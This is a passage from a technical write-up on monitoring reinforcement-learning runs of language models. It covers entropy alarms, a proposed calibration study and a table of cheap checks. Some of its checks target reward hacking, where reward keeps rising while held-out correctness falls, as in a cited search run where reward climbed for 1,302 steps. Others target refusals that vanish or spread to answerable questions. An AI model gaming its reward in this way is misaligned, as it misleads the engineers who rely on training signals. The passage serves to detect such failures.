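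Partial controls such as Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov change how entropy responds to training, even though they don't hold it at an exact value. An alarm threshold chosen from runs without them needs to be tested again on runs that use them.

### How to test an entropy alarm

A proper test would measure calibration and entropy at the same checkpoints in many runs, using a fixed set of questions that never appear in training. It would need to measure confidence with something other than token probability, such as agreement between samples, because token probability overlaps too much with entropy. A run could count as overconfident once average confidence minus accuracy is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two checkpoints in a row. The study should also report ECE, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the average.

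The question set must be large enough to detect such a change. By Verma's figures, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Using the same 1,000 questions at every checkpoint further reduces the noise in the measured change, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel. With only 16 samples per question, a model evenly split between two answers shows an average agreement of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This bias disappears as the model becomes certain, so the study would somewhat underestimate the growth in confidence.

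Some of the runs must stay calibrated so that the researchers can measure false alarms. Sixty runs might cover several base models and tasks, with both binary rewards and rewards that include a calibration term. The researchers should choose the threshold on some model families and test it on others, and analyse runs with entropy control separately. Even with sixty runs, the estimates would be imprecise. If thirty runs become overconfident and the alarm catches 24 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. If the alarm never goes off in the thirty runs that stay calibrated, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

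Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the first checkpoint at which the run counts as overconfident. A study that tests calibration every 25 steps cannot reliably measure a lead of ten steps. Verma reports that in one series of failing search agents, the number of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell, and suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. That lead would be useful if it holds up, but the evidence comes from four failed versions, and Verma gives no count of how often healthy runs show the same rise.

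The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common overconfidence is. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of the runs that become overconfident and goes off in 20% of the others. Then 80% of alarms are correct if half of all runs become overconfident, but only 31% are correct if a tenth do.

Entropy also has to do better than signals engineers already have, so tests should compare it with reward alone and with an alarm that goes off at a fixed step, such as step 100. Entropy falls early in most ordinary GRPO runs, so the fixed-step alarm might catch many of the same cases. The scale of a reward depends on its design. In one set of Jayadas and colleagues' runs, the reward that gave credit for formatting reached the highest training score, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The reward comparison should therefore use changes in reward within each run, or the share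 of fully correct answers.

Such a study is affordable with small models. Jayadas and colleagues paid roughly $120 to $140 for each full run of about 312 steps, so sixty similar runs would cost about $8,000, not counting the calibration tests. Teams that have kept old checkpoints and logs could start without new training, since measuring calibration only requires running the saved models.

### Cheap measures to log beside entropy

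Until someone runs such a study, engineers can measure the failures directly at regular checkpoints. Each measure below detects something that policy entropy can miss.

| Measure | Warning sign | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on known answers, beside the entropy of those answers | Log loss rises above entropy | Overconfidence on average | Errors in opposite directions that cancel |
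| ECE, with average confidence and accuracy | Confidence grows faster than accuracy | Overconfidence at particular levels of confidence | Confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong answers |
| Answer entropy on fixed questions | It falls while accuracy stays flat | A model settling on wrong answers | Wrong answers that were unanimous from the start |
| Refusals on unanswerable and answerable questions | Refusals vanish on the first kind or spread to the second | Lost or excessive refusals | False statements on questions the model should answer |
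| Correctness check kept out of training | Reward rises while this score falls | Reward hacking | Exploits that fool both checks |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | The share approaches 100% | Learning that has stalled | Any harm that occurs while learning continues |
| Response length and share cut off at the limit | A sudden change from the starting level | Breakdowns such as that of the 7B Clip-Cov run | Wrong answers of normal length |

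The hidden correctness check is especially important because the reward can keep rising during a failure. In one of Verma's search runs, it climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For response length, von Csefalvay suggests recording the model's typical length before reinforcement learning and investigating if the average changes by more than 30%. This limit is also a rule of thumb, but a change in length is easy to investigate by reading a few responses.

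These tests can add little compute to training. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 questions takes 8,000 responses. A training step with 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt takes 1,024, so one test generates about as many responses as eight steps. Running it every 100 steps adds about 8% to generation. Accuracy, agreement, ECE and answer entropy can all be calculated from the same samples, and some of the questions can be unanswerable. A sharp rise or fall in policy entropy is a reason to run the next test early.
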